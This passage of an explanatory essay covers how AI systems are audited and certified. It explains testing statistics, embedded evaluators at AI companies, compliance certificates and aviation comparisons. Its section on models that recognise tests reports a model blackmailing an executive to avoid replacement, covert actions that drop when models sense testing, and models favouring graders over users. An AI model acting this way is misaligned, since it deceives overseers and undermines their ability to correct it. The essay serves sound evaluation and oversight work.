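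A single failure in the 3,000 trials would raise the bound to about 15,800 a day. An audit with one failure is therefore only slightly weaker evidence than an audit with none, although the difference looks much larger in a press release.

Related prompts weaken the result. If the 3,000 prompts are 300 questions in ten wordings each, and the wording makes no difference to whether the chatbot succeeds, the auditor has only 300 independent trials. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 1%, or 100,000 failures a day. Similarly, if a developer fixes the failures from one audit and reruns the same prompts, the new score mostly shows that the fixes worked on those prompts.

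An audit also counts only the failures its grader catches. If the grader catches a share s of them, n clean verdicts put an upper bound of about 3/(ns) on the failure rate. The content filter in Jin and colleagues' experiment missed 46% of unsafe content. For a grader with the same miss rate, s is 0.54, and 3,000 clean verdicts are compatible with about 18,500 failures a day.

Aviation engineers met this problem decades ago. Flight-control software is meant to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years of running a single copy. Butler and Finelli (1993) concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no practical amount of testing could confirm such a rate. Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*.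 They showed that if the only evidence is a period without failures, the system has roughly an even chance of running for the same length of time again without one. The chatbot would therefore have a roughly even chance of handling its next 3,000 requests, or about 26 seconds of traffic, without a failure.

Unlike an aircraft maker, an AI company can run millions of tests in parallel. But a person can't read millions of answers, so the company needs an automatic grader, and the bound depends on how many failures that grader misses.

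### Right once and right every time

Most published scores measure how often a model is right on one attempt. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) also measured how often models are right every time. Its 544 questions are easy for people and include counting how many mugs in a picture have no steam. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change details such as names or layout but need the same skill.

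Eighteen models each answered every question six times. If c of a model's six answers to a question are right, the chance that four drawn at random are all right is C(c, 4)/C(6, 4), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. A model that is right five times out of six scores 83% on the usual measure but 5/15, or 33%, on this one. Multiplying the results for the four questions in a family gives the chance that all 16 answers are right.

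The top five models scored 96% to 98% on a single attempt. On the stricter measure they averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. On the most lenient measure, which requires only one right answer in 16 attempts, all five scored 100%. An auditor could therefore report a score as low as 80.5% or as high as 100% for the same model on the same questions, depending on the definition of a pass.

If errors were spread evenly across questions, a model that is right 97% of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). Kelly and colleagues measured 85.8%, so the models must have failed repeatedly on some questions and almost never on others. Across all 18 models, visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. A customer whose work is reading photographs would see many more failures than the average suggests.

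The researchers kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had got wrong, so these scores don't estimate how often models fail at everyday tasks. Most of the models in the final results came out after the researchers finished collecting questions, so the selection did not target them directly. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly without a calculator or web search. The models had no tools or system prompt, so the results are weak evidence of how a deployed agent with both would behave.

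### When the test differs from real use

The rule of three holds only if the test prompts are a random sample of real requests. Suppose 30 of the auditor's 3,000 prompts included a photograph, but 20% of customers' requests do. Thirty trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 9.5% on photographs. Even if the chatbot never fails on text, it could then fail on 1.9% of all requests, or 190,000 a day. The auditor could reduce this figure by testing more photographs, but only after learning what customers send, which nobody knows before launch.

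An agent's tools and harness can also differ, so OpenAI recommends in its guidance on third-party evaluations that reports state which claim a test was set up to examine.

Evaluators sometimes make a test unlike deployment on purpose. OpenAI describes cyberattack tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute gave models internet access and switched off the filters that normally block such activity, to measure what the models could do without them. Customers may not be able to get the dangerous behaviour found in such a test from the product, because its filters are on. But passing a test with the filters on doesn't show what would happen if they failed.

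Updates are harder to allow for, because when an operator changes the model or its instructions, the auditor has no trials of the new system. The old trials count only to the extent that the new system behaves like the old one, and the auditor has to defend that assumption. Anthropic's length cap for Claude Code shows how weeks of testing can miss a problem caused by a one-line change. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to list the conditions under which they remain valid, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. An attestation can help by showing whether the model that answers is the one the auditor tested.

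Zhao asks for similar details before counting an evaluation as evidence. To support a claim that an agent catches users with more permissions than they need, the report should name the exact system and the version of each tool. It should also compare the result with that of a trivial method, since a test that a trivial method passes shows little about the agent. Someone should be able to rerun the test with the same versions. Even then, Zhao says, the evaluation can't show that the result will hold in a new deployment or with a new source of data.

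### Models that recognise a test

A test can match real use closely and still mislead if the system detects that it is being tested and behaves differently. Volkswagen's engineers programmed diesel cars to do this, but a language model may do it without anyone intending it, because its training data contains many descriptions of AI tests.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) measured how well models recognise tests. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and had each model estimate how likely each one was to be a test. They scored the models by how often a randomly chosen test got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model at the time, scored 0.83, and the human baseline was 0.92.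 Models and people both did better on agent transcripts than on chats. Current models may well score higher than those tested.

Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) placed Claude Opus 4 in an invented company, where it learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. In one version, they told the model to consider first whether the situation was a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was in a test.

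If an auditor ran this scenario and the model recognised it as a test 80% of the time, the auditor would measure a blackmail rate of about 16% (0.8 × 6.5% + 0.2 × 55.1%), less than a third of the 55.1% rate in runs the model took to be real. But Lynch and colleagues did not control whether the model concluded it was being tested, so something else about those runs may have affected both that conclusion and the blackmail. The scenario was also deliberately extreme, and the figures do not measure how often a model would do this at a real company.

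*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research, tested a training method meant to stop models from acting covertly against their instructions. Across 26 evaluations, the method reduced the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often mentioned in their reasoning that they were being tested, and when the researchers varied this awareness, they found that it made covert actions less common. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models recognising the tests, so an auditor can't assume that the 0.4% rate applies to ordinary use.

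Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) refers to further work with OpenAI on this question. One project found that models' awareness of oversight affects their behaviour. Another found that as training by reward continues, models can increasingly favour what the grader prefers over what the user asked for. A model trained this way might do well in an audit because it has learned what graders prefer.

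None of these studies gives a correction factor that an auditor could apply to a score. The size of the effect depends on the model and the scenario. The most direct remedy is to examine what the system did in real use, which requires the operator's records.

### What an auditor gets to see

Most outside assessments rely on public information and public products, according to Brundage and colleagues. With only these, an auditor can measure how often a product fails on prompts they thought of. More access lets them ask different questions:

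| Access | What the auditor sees | What they can investigate with it |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | Replies to the auditor's own prompts | How often the product fails on those prompts |
| Extra access to models | Unedited reasoning, unreleased versions, the model without its filters | Whether the model suspects a test, and whether a good result comes from the model or from a filter |
| Model internals | The weights and the values computed inside the model | Whether the model has tendencies that ordinary prompts don't bring out |
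| Records and staff | Training data, earlier test results, logs of internal use, interviews | Whether the company left out bad results, and what its systems did outside tests |

Records of earlier tests are valuable because a company can choose which results to publish. Suppose a system fails on one request in a thousand, and the company runs five test suites of 1,000 prompts each. Each suite has a 37% chance of finding no failures, so the company has a 90% chance of getting at least one suite with no failures. If it publishes only that one, a reader who applies the rule of three will be misled about how much testing the company did and what it found. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings.

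Access to a model's internals gives an auditor only partial evidence of how the model will behave after deployment. An auditor with the weights can run as many tests as time and budget allow and can look for signs that the model represents a situation as a test. But nobody can yet use a large model's weights to work out everything it will do.

### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same conclusion after very different amounts of checking. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much an auditor took on trust. The last column of the table gives examples of what an auditor might be entitled to say at each level. Their wording does not come from the proposal.

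| Level | How the auditor works | Status in January 2026 | What the auditor could say |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on the company's information and looks mainly at one system | The best current practice, and the proposed baseline for all leading AI systems | "If what the company told us is correct, this version met these criteria in our tests." |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and examines risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers | "We checked the company's main safety claims against its internal records." |
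| AAL-3 | Takes still fewer assumptions for granted and covers more systems and processes | Not yet feasible | "Our conclusion depends little on the company's own account." |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible | "The company could not have hidden anything that would change our conclusion." |

A higher level reduces the risk that the company misled the auditor but does not remove the sampling problem. An AAL-4 auditor who ran 3,000 clean trials would have excellent reason to believe the trials were genuine, but would still have an upper bound of one failure per thousand trials. The auditor could lower that bound only with other evidence, such as records of real use or a proof about the software around the model.

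Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit should go beyond the deployed product to cover the company's information security, its internal use of models and how it makes decisions about safety, because a model that never reaches customers can still cause harm. This makes the audit more useful to a regulator, but a hospital choosing a chatbot still needs tests of the configuration it will use.

### Evaluators inside the companies

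In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests leading AI models, had begun receiving "employee-like access". Anthropic reasoned that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. Evaluators can examine this material and publish their conclusions.

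The team has six members. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Сизов's (2026) Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

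OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has a narrower task than METR has at Anthropic.

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models try to undermine the company's control over them and whether its monitoring would detect this. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

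METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's own tests missed. METR will set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the internals of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers but also plans to publish findings.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has the shortest assignment. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, starting in early December, of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Transluce's staff can read models' unedited reasoning and many transcripts from earlier training and tests. They will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish results about such models. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive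 the full findings.

Critics say these terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also includes OpenAI's reply that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

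### What continuing access adds

An outside auditor usually tests one version of a system at one time. An evaluator who stays can follow changes as they happen and ask why a result that looked bad in March is missing from a report in June. They can also study real use, where the sampling problem is smaller. Suppose an evaluator could check a random 1% of the chatbot's ten million daily requests. If the evaluator caught every failure in the sample, one day with no failures found would lower the bound to 300 failures a day, and thirty such days would lower it to ten, provided the bank did not change the system during that time. These requests would also come from real customers, so the model would have no artificial test to recognise.

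No announced programme does this for customers' conversations. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI's initial assessments focus on models during training and internal use. Apollo's plan comes closest, because Apollo will examine the claim, among others, that models have not tried to undermine controls while OpenAI's own staff were using them.

Evaluators with deep access have already found differences between what a company published and what it knew. In August 2026, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic was less certain. It put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

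This difference affected METR's judgement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A reader of the public report would have had little reason to suspect this. METR (2026) also published an updated version of its earlier review of a February report, and expected Anthropic to change its public report accordingly.

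These findings concern the pace of Anthropic's research, so they are not direct evidence of how a deployed chatbot behaves. But they show that an evaluator with access to internal figures can correct an impression that outsiders could not have checked.

### A conclusion without its evidence

METR then made its own estimate of the speed-up, and the public had to take most of it on trust. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

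METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a much broader scope than the categories it announced in October. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different estimate.

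Liam Byrne, the chair of a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the material could help other AI developers, but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

Some assessments lose less to redaction. Earlier in 2026, METR examined the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that, except where noted, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. Redaction is a bigger problem for readers when the evidence is open to interpretation, as it was in the October assessment, because they need the evidence to judge the evaluator's interpretation.

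### How independent are the evaluators?

An evaluator who works at a company for months may come to share its assumptions, and depends on it for access. Gyges (2026) makes the strongest version of this complaint in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but those examiners have legal authority. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would require METR to withdraw.

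METR took no payment from Anthropic for the October assessment, although it used free access to the company's models. Transluce isn't accepting payment from OpenAI either. Refusing payment removes one conflict of interest but leaves others. OpenAI approves which Transluce staff may take part and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

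Few people outside the industry have the skills to evaluate AI systems, so evaluators with no ties to it would be hard to find. Brundage and colleagues recommend that evaluators disclose financial relationships and observe a waiting period before moving between companies and audit work. They also want standard contracts, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and a body that audits the auditors. METR's record is somewhat reassuring, since it has publicly disagreed with Anthropic while relying on it for access. But published disagreements don't show how many others an evaluator chose not to raise.

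Limits on access are easier to check than motives, if the evaluator is allowed to describe them. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo Research calls its right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that, according to Nightingale's researchers, the limits on Apollo's access could prevent it from reaching a definitive finding. If they do, the right verdict in Zhao's terms would be "undecidable", and OpenAI could not fairly say that its models had passed the assessment.

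## What does a certificate or compliance report certify?

Customers usually get a certificate or a compliance report from a supplier, and few will ever read an evaluator's findings from inside an AI company. Suppose the bank buys its loan agent from a software company, which offers an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a SOC 2 report and a declaration of conformity under the EU AI Act. All three documents could be genuine even if no outsider had ever tested the agent on a loan application.

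### What each document covers

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers an organisation's procedures, a SOC 2 report covers its controls over customers' data and systems, and an AI Act assessment covers one AI system.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | SOC 2 report | AI Act conformity assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | A certification body | A licensed US accountant | The provider itself for most listed uses; an outside "notified body" for some biometric systems and many products |
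| What they examine | Policies, risk assessments, records of reviews | The design of controls and, usually, samples of how they worked over some months | The quality management system and the system's technical documentation |
| Whether anyone tests the AI system's behaviour | The certifier doesn't have to | The accountant tests controls, not the quality of answers | The provider must; a notified body can run its own tests |
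| How long it lasts | Usually three years, with yearly checks | It describes a past period, and customers expect a new one each year | A notified body's certificate lasts up to four or five years |
| What change ends it | No model update ends it automatically | None, because it covers the past | A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment |

### An organisation's procedures

A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and routines that an organisation uses to handle a subject such as security or AI. ISO describes ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, as the first international standard with requirements for an AI management system. The standard applies to organisations that develop, provide or use AI.

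An auditor might ask the bank's supplier who is responsible for the loan agent's risks, when that person last reviewed them, and what the company did about any problems. If the supplier considered the risk that the agent would treat men and women differently, set a limit for the difference and followed its own procedure, it may well conform to the standard. The auditor doesn't have to measure the difference. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) points out that the standard leaves the definition of high or unacceptable risk to context, contracts or the law, so two companies with very different limits can hold the same certificate.

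This makes the certificate modest evidence of care. It shows that an outsider found a working process for noticing and handling risks, which many companies lack. But Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2026) point out in *CEDAR-42001* that it does not certify that a deployed system is safe or secure.

A finding of conformity can leave out a lot about the quality of a company's practices. Surve and colleagues broke the standard's main clauses into 159 audit questions and added a score for how well each practice was carried out, monitored and improved. They applied this method to an invented company with a fleet of self-driving vehicles. The company conformed on 89.9% of the audit entries, but only 34.3% of the conforming entries were rated high assurance. Other reasonable ways of scoring put that share between 22.4% and 46.2%. Because the scores were also invented, the example shows that conformity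 and quality can differ, but not how much they differ in real companies.

Surve and colleagues also applied the method to a real accident. In October 2023, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi stopped, then pulled over, as programmed, while the pedestrian was still underneath it. The car had lost track of the pedestrian, its software chose the wrong response, and remote staff could not step in before it finished pulling over. A finding that a company's risk management falls short of a clause in ISO/IEC 42001 would not by itself identify whether the tracking, the choice of response or the remote supervision needs work.

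Certificates last much longer than most AI configurations. The general rule for management systems, according to the accreditation body IAS (2021), is that the certifier must return within 12 months of its certification decision and at least once each calendar year after that, except in recertification years. A supplier that edits its system prompt every week could make about 50 edits between visits. Some certifiers have issued certificates for only one year, partly to make sure that clients pay for the next check. European Accreditation ruled in *Certification Documents and Consistency with Recertification Cycle* (2026) that this practice violates the certification requirements.

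The certifiers are also new to this work. *LAAF* (2026) reports that accredited certification to ISO/IEC 42001 began only in 2024–2025 and calls the evidence on adoption thin. ISO (2025) has since published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for certifiers, including the specialist knowledge their auditors need, and has clauses on suspending, withdrawing or narrowing a certificate.

### An accountant's report on controls

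A SOC 2 is an examination, not a certification, although companies often advertise a "SOC 2 certification". It covers a company that handles other companies' data, such as a cloud provider. In Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, Amy Pawlicki of the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, says a licensed accountant performs the examination and that it provides the same level of assurance as an audit of financial statements.

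A type 1 report assesses whether the company has designed suitable controls as of a certain date. A type 2 report also assesses whether the controls worked over a period, often between three and twelve months. For example, the accountant might pick 25 employees who left during that period and check whether the company closed their accounts promptly. For an AI company, the results are useful evidence about who could have reached the model's weights or customers' prompts, but not about the advice the model gives.

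The report can cover up to five subjects: security, availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity. Processing integrity is the most relevant to the system's behaviour, because it concerns whether processing is complete, accurate and authorised. But a company can leave it out, so a customer can learn very little from a badge on a website. Pawlicki advises reading the report itself, which describes the controls and gives the accountant's opinion on them. The bank should check that the report covers the product it is buying, and when the reporting period ended. If the period ended in June and the bank signs in November, the report does not cover the last five months.

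### When providers assess themselves

The AI Act requires a conformity assessment of every high-risk system before it goes on the market. This requirement takes effect on the same dates as the logging duties, starting in December 2027. Under Article 43, the provider does the assessment itself for most Annex III uses, including hiring, education, credit scoring, critical infrastructure, law enforcement, border control and the courts.

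In a self-assessment, the provider checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, that the technical documentation shows the AI system meets them too, and that it developed the system as documented. It then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the system. A CE mark on a hiring tool therefore means that the provider has declared it compliant. The authorities can ask for the documents later, and a false declaration has legal consequences, but nobody outside the company has to examine the tool before it gets the mark.

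Providers of biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces or emotions, may assess themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise a notified body, an assessor designated by an EU country, must assess the system. AI in a regulated product goes through that product's usual procedure, which for many medical devices also involves a notified body.

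A provider that assesses itself can still do so thoroughly. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), which uses facial emotion recognition as its example, recommends a catalogue of criteria from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, the catalogue covers the technical characteristics of a particular system, including its fairness and reliability. The paper also warns that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not automatically mean a system complies with the Act.

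The EU AI Act requires more direct testing of behaviour than ISO/IEC 42001 or SOC 2 does. Providers must set measures and thresholds that suit a high-risk system's purpose, then test the system against them. If a notified body isn't satisfied with those tests, it must run its own. However, the tests still cover only a sample of the system's behaviour, and under self-assessment the provider chooses the test, the threshold and the grader.

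A provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. The Act defines this as a change that the first assessment did not plan for and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after release, changes the provider described in advance do not count. This is sensible, because otherwise every small update would require a new assessment. But the provider itself usually decides whether a change affects compliance, and it may not discover that a change does so until the system has been in use for a while.

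### The Delve allegations

All these documents depend on the evidence that the assessor receives. In March 2026 an anonymous former customer accused Delve, an American start-up that sells software for preparing compliance audits, of faking such evidence for hundreds of clients. Delve denies the accusation.

In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) alleged that the company's software came with ten standard risks, three invented security incidents and ready-made minutes of board meetings that had never happened, all of which customers could accept with a click. By this account, a web page listing the customer's security measures went live before the customer had done any work, and included tests that the customer never carried out. DeepDelver also alleged that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions, and that audit firms signed nearly identical reports without checking them. The price for a SOC 2 fell from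 $15,000 to $6,000, with ISO 27001 and a security test included, when the customer threatened to go elsewhere.

Delve said in its *Response to Misleading Claims* that it issues no reports, and that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and reach their own opinions. It said the minutes and policies were templates for customers to edit, and attributed the similarity between reports to standard sets of controls that the whole industry uses. In April the founders described the accusations as a smear campaign built on fabricated claims and selected screenshots.

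The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reported that the start-up accelerator Y Combinator had removed Delve from its directory. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* named three clients that were moving to competitors. According to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Embattled startup Delve has ‘parted ways’ with Y Combinator*, which summarizes TechCrunch's reporting, Delve stopped working with some audit firms, offered customers free new audits and admitted it had grown too fast. None of this establishes fraud, and these reports describe allegations and a denial, not findings by a court or regulator.

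Similar wording is weak evidence either way, since honest auditors use templates too. The dates could be stronger evidence. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) relays a claim that some conclusions existed before the periods they covered had ended. Even with a template, an auditor can't know in May that a control worked in June. But an auditor might innocently prepare a draft and correct it later, so an investigator would need the auditor's working papers, which should record the samples chosen, the date of each test and the results.

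By its own account, Delve organised the customer's evidence, supplied a draft report for the customer to edit, and offered a choice of auditors from its network, all before the auditors tested the controls. The customer, Delve and the auditor all benefit from a quick, clean report. The customer needs it to win a contract, Delve sells speed, and an auditor who finds too many problems may get less work through Delve. The bank that later relies on the report has the most to lose from a bad one, but it neither chooses nor pays the auditor. KPMG, itself an audit firm, names undue influence and self-interest as the most common threats to auditors' independence in deals with software suppliers.

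In February, before the Delve allegations, Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* reported accountants' concerns that high-volume work was damaging quality. Pawlicki says most companies and accountants do the work properly, and the Delve case can't show how many don't.

Other accountants check the auditors, but not often. AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025) requires enrolled firms to have a review every three years. Since May 2026, the AICPA has told reviewers that one SOC 2 file is often not enough. Where they see signs of elevated risk, they may examine about five files from different partners and look for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests across them, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*.

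This should expose a firm that copies all its reports, but it would work less well against one that copies only some of them. If a tenth of a firm's reports were copies of one another, five files chosen at random would include two or more of the copies, enough to notice the match, only about 8% of the time. Comparing the files with earlier years' reports improves the odds.

### A certified car on the road

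A product can pass a genuine test and still behave differently in use, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did. American regulators certified the cars after laboratory tests, in which a car runs on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. The cars' software detected the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and switched the pollution controls fully on, then reduced them on the road.

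Engineers at West Virginia University found the difference in 2014 by putting portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and driving them around California. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, and another emitted 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens had passed the laboratory test. Regulators investigated, found that a recall had not solved the problem, and threatened to withhold approval for the next year's models. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had installed software to defeat the test. The EU has since added a road test to its approval procedure for new cars.

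The engineers needed ordinary driving conditions, their own instruments and a quantity that everyone measures in the same way. They did not need to read the software or persuade anyone at Volkswagen to talk. Someone investigating an AI service can often observe it under ordinary conditions with their own tools, for example by sending requests that look like a customer's and recording the answers. A common measure is harder to find, because there is no agreed unit for misleading advice. An outsider also needs the bank's permission to send its agent a thousand loan applications, whereas the engineers could drive the car they were testing.

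### How aviation certifies software

Regulators have certified aircraft for decades, and commercial flying is now very safe. Manufacturers in the United States and Europe usually follow a standard called DO-178C for aircraft software. It assigns software to one of five levels according to how much harm a failure could cause. Before the main work begins, the manufacturer and the regulator agree on a plan for what evidence the manufacturer will produce.

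*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) explains that, at the strictest level, the manufacturer must be able to trace every requirement to the code and tests that fulfil it, and every piece of code back to a requirement. Code that no requirement calls for counts as a fault even if it works. Someone other than the author must be able to review the evidence, and the evidence must demonstrate the property in question rather than merely show that a document exists.

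Like ISO/IEC 42001, aviation certification relies heavily on evidence about process, because testing alone can't confirm the very low failure rates aviation needs. But DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, applies the process to one program and connects each step to the finished code. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor can approve the way a company reviews its models without following any one model from requirement to result.

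Changes are also strictly controlled. Zietsman describes the rules in DO-330, a companion standard for tools that help develop or check aircraft software. A tool keeps its approval if nothing relevant has changed, though the manufacturer must still justify keeping it. If only the tool's surroundings have changed, the manufacturer must show that the new surroundings are equivalent to the old. If the tool itself has changed, the manufacturer must work out which parts of the old approval still hold and renew the rest.

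Once an aircraft is in service, its manufacturer must report certain failures to the regulator, which can order every airline to make a repair or stop flying the model. In the United States, an individual aircraft's certificate of airworthiness usually has no fixed end date and stays valid as long as the owner maintains the aircraft as required.

Even this system can fail badly. Two certified Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing employees had done much of the certification assessment on the regulator's behalf. Software that repeatedly pushed the nose down was central to both crashes. Regulators around the world grounded the model after the second crash, and it returned to service in the United States only in late 2020, with changes to the software and pilot training.

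### Which of these conditions AI systems meet

An AI developer can plan at least some of its evidence in advance by fixing the tests, the grader and the pass mark before it sees any results. It can also trace requirements through the ordinary software around the model, such as a gate that checks outgoing email, but not through the model itself, because nobody wrote the model's weights to satisfy individual requirements. A report for the European aviation regulator, quoted by Zietsman, calls the link between requirements and implementation "statistical rather than deterministic". Aviation bodies are now drafting an AI standard, ED-324, that would instead rely on tracing the data and the model's origins and on statistical limits on performance.

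Controlling changes is technically feasible, since hashes and attestations can show that a model or prompt differs from the one an assessor examined. It is difficult in practice because operators change their systems often and the effects are hard to predict. American regulators have a partial solution for medical devices, which Zietsman considers the closest existing rule to an expiry condition. A manufacturer can get approval for a plan that states which changes it may make to its AI and what performance the changed version must reach. Changes within the plan don't need a new application.

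AI is furthest behind in reports from service. The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale and report serious incidents, but providers can report only the failures that someone has noticed. A plane crash is obvious, and investigators usually recover recorders built to survive it. An applicant whom the bank's agent wrongly refuses, however, may never find out that the refusal was wrong, or that software made the decision.

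### Certificates for one deployment

Several proposals would tie a certificate to one system in one setting. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) describes a deployment by its model, data, possible actions, human oversight, technical controls and intended use. An assessor would score it from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment with its intended purpose, effects on third parties, control and auditability. The system would be approved only if all five scores reached the thresholds for its country and field. If every threshold were 70, a system that scored 40 on control would be refused even if it scored 80 or more on the other four.

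The certificate would include an expiry date and a hash of the evidence. The issuer could revoke it after an incident or if the system changed beyond its approved scope. The issuer would publish any revocation in a transparency log. Insurers could then refuse to cover a system without a valid certificate.

The formula needs to be fixed before anyone could use it. Saparning defines risk as the probability and severity of harm but requires a high risk score to pass, so a more dangerous system would pass more easily unless the scale is reversed. Saparning also claims that mismatched hashes would expose fake audits, but they would reveal only changes made after the hash was recorded, as with the seal on a log. Saparning reports no trial of the scheme.

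Zietsman would start smaller, with the system prompt or other document that instructs an AI system. Each document would have to state how to check that the system follows it, which events invalidate it and who must then review it. In a companion study, 37% of such documents fell below a threshold for structural quality set by Zietsman's own framework. Zietsman does not test whether better documents lead to better behaviour.

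AIUC-1, a commercial certification standard for AI agents, launched in 2025. It combines a review of a company's controls with repeated technical tests of the agent, so it is closer to a test of behaviour than an ISO/IEC 42001 audit is. To find out whether certified agents fail less often, researchers would need failure records from certified and uncertified agents doing similar work.

If a certificate lapsed when the system changed, customers would also need a way to notice the change. The certificate could list the hashes of the model, prompt and tools, and the customer's software could compare them with a fresh attestation before each session, much as Sol pbc's app already checks the company's server. Deciding which changes should end the certificate is harder. If every edit did, a company that revises its prompt weekly would need a new assessment each week, which only automated tests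 could make affordable. But an exemption for minor edits might well have covered the one-line length cap that made Claude Code worse.

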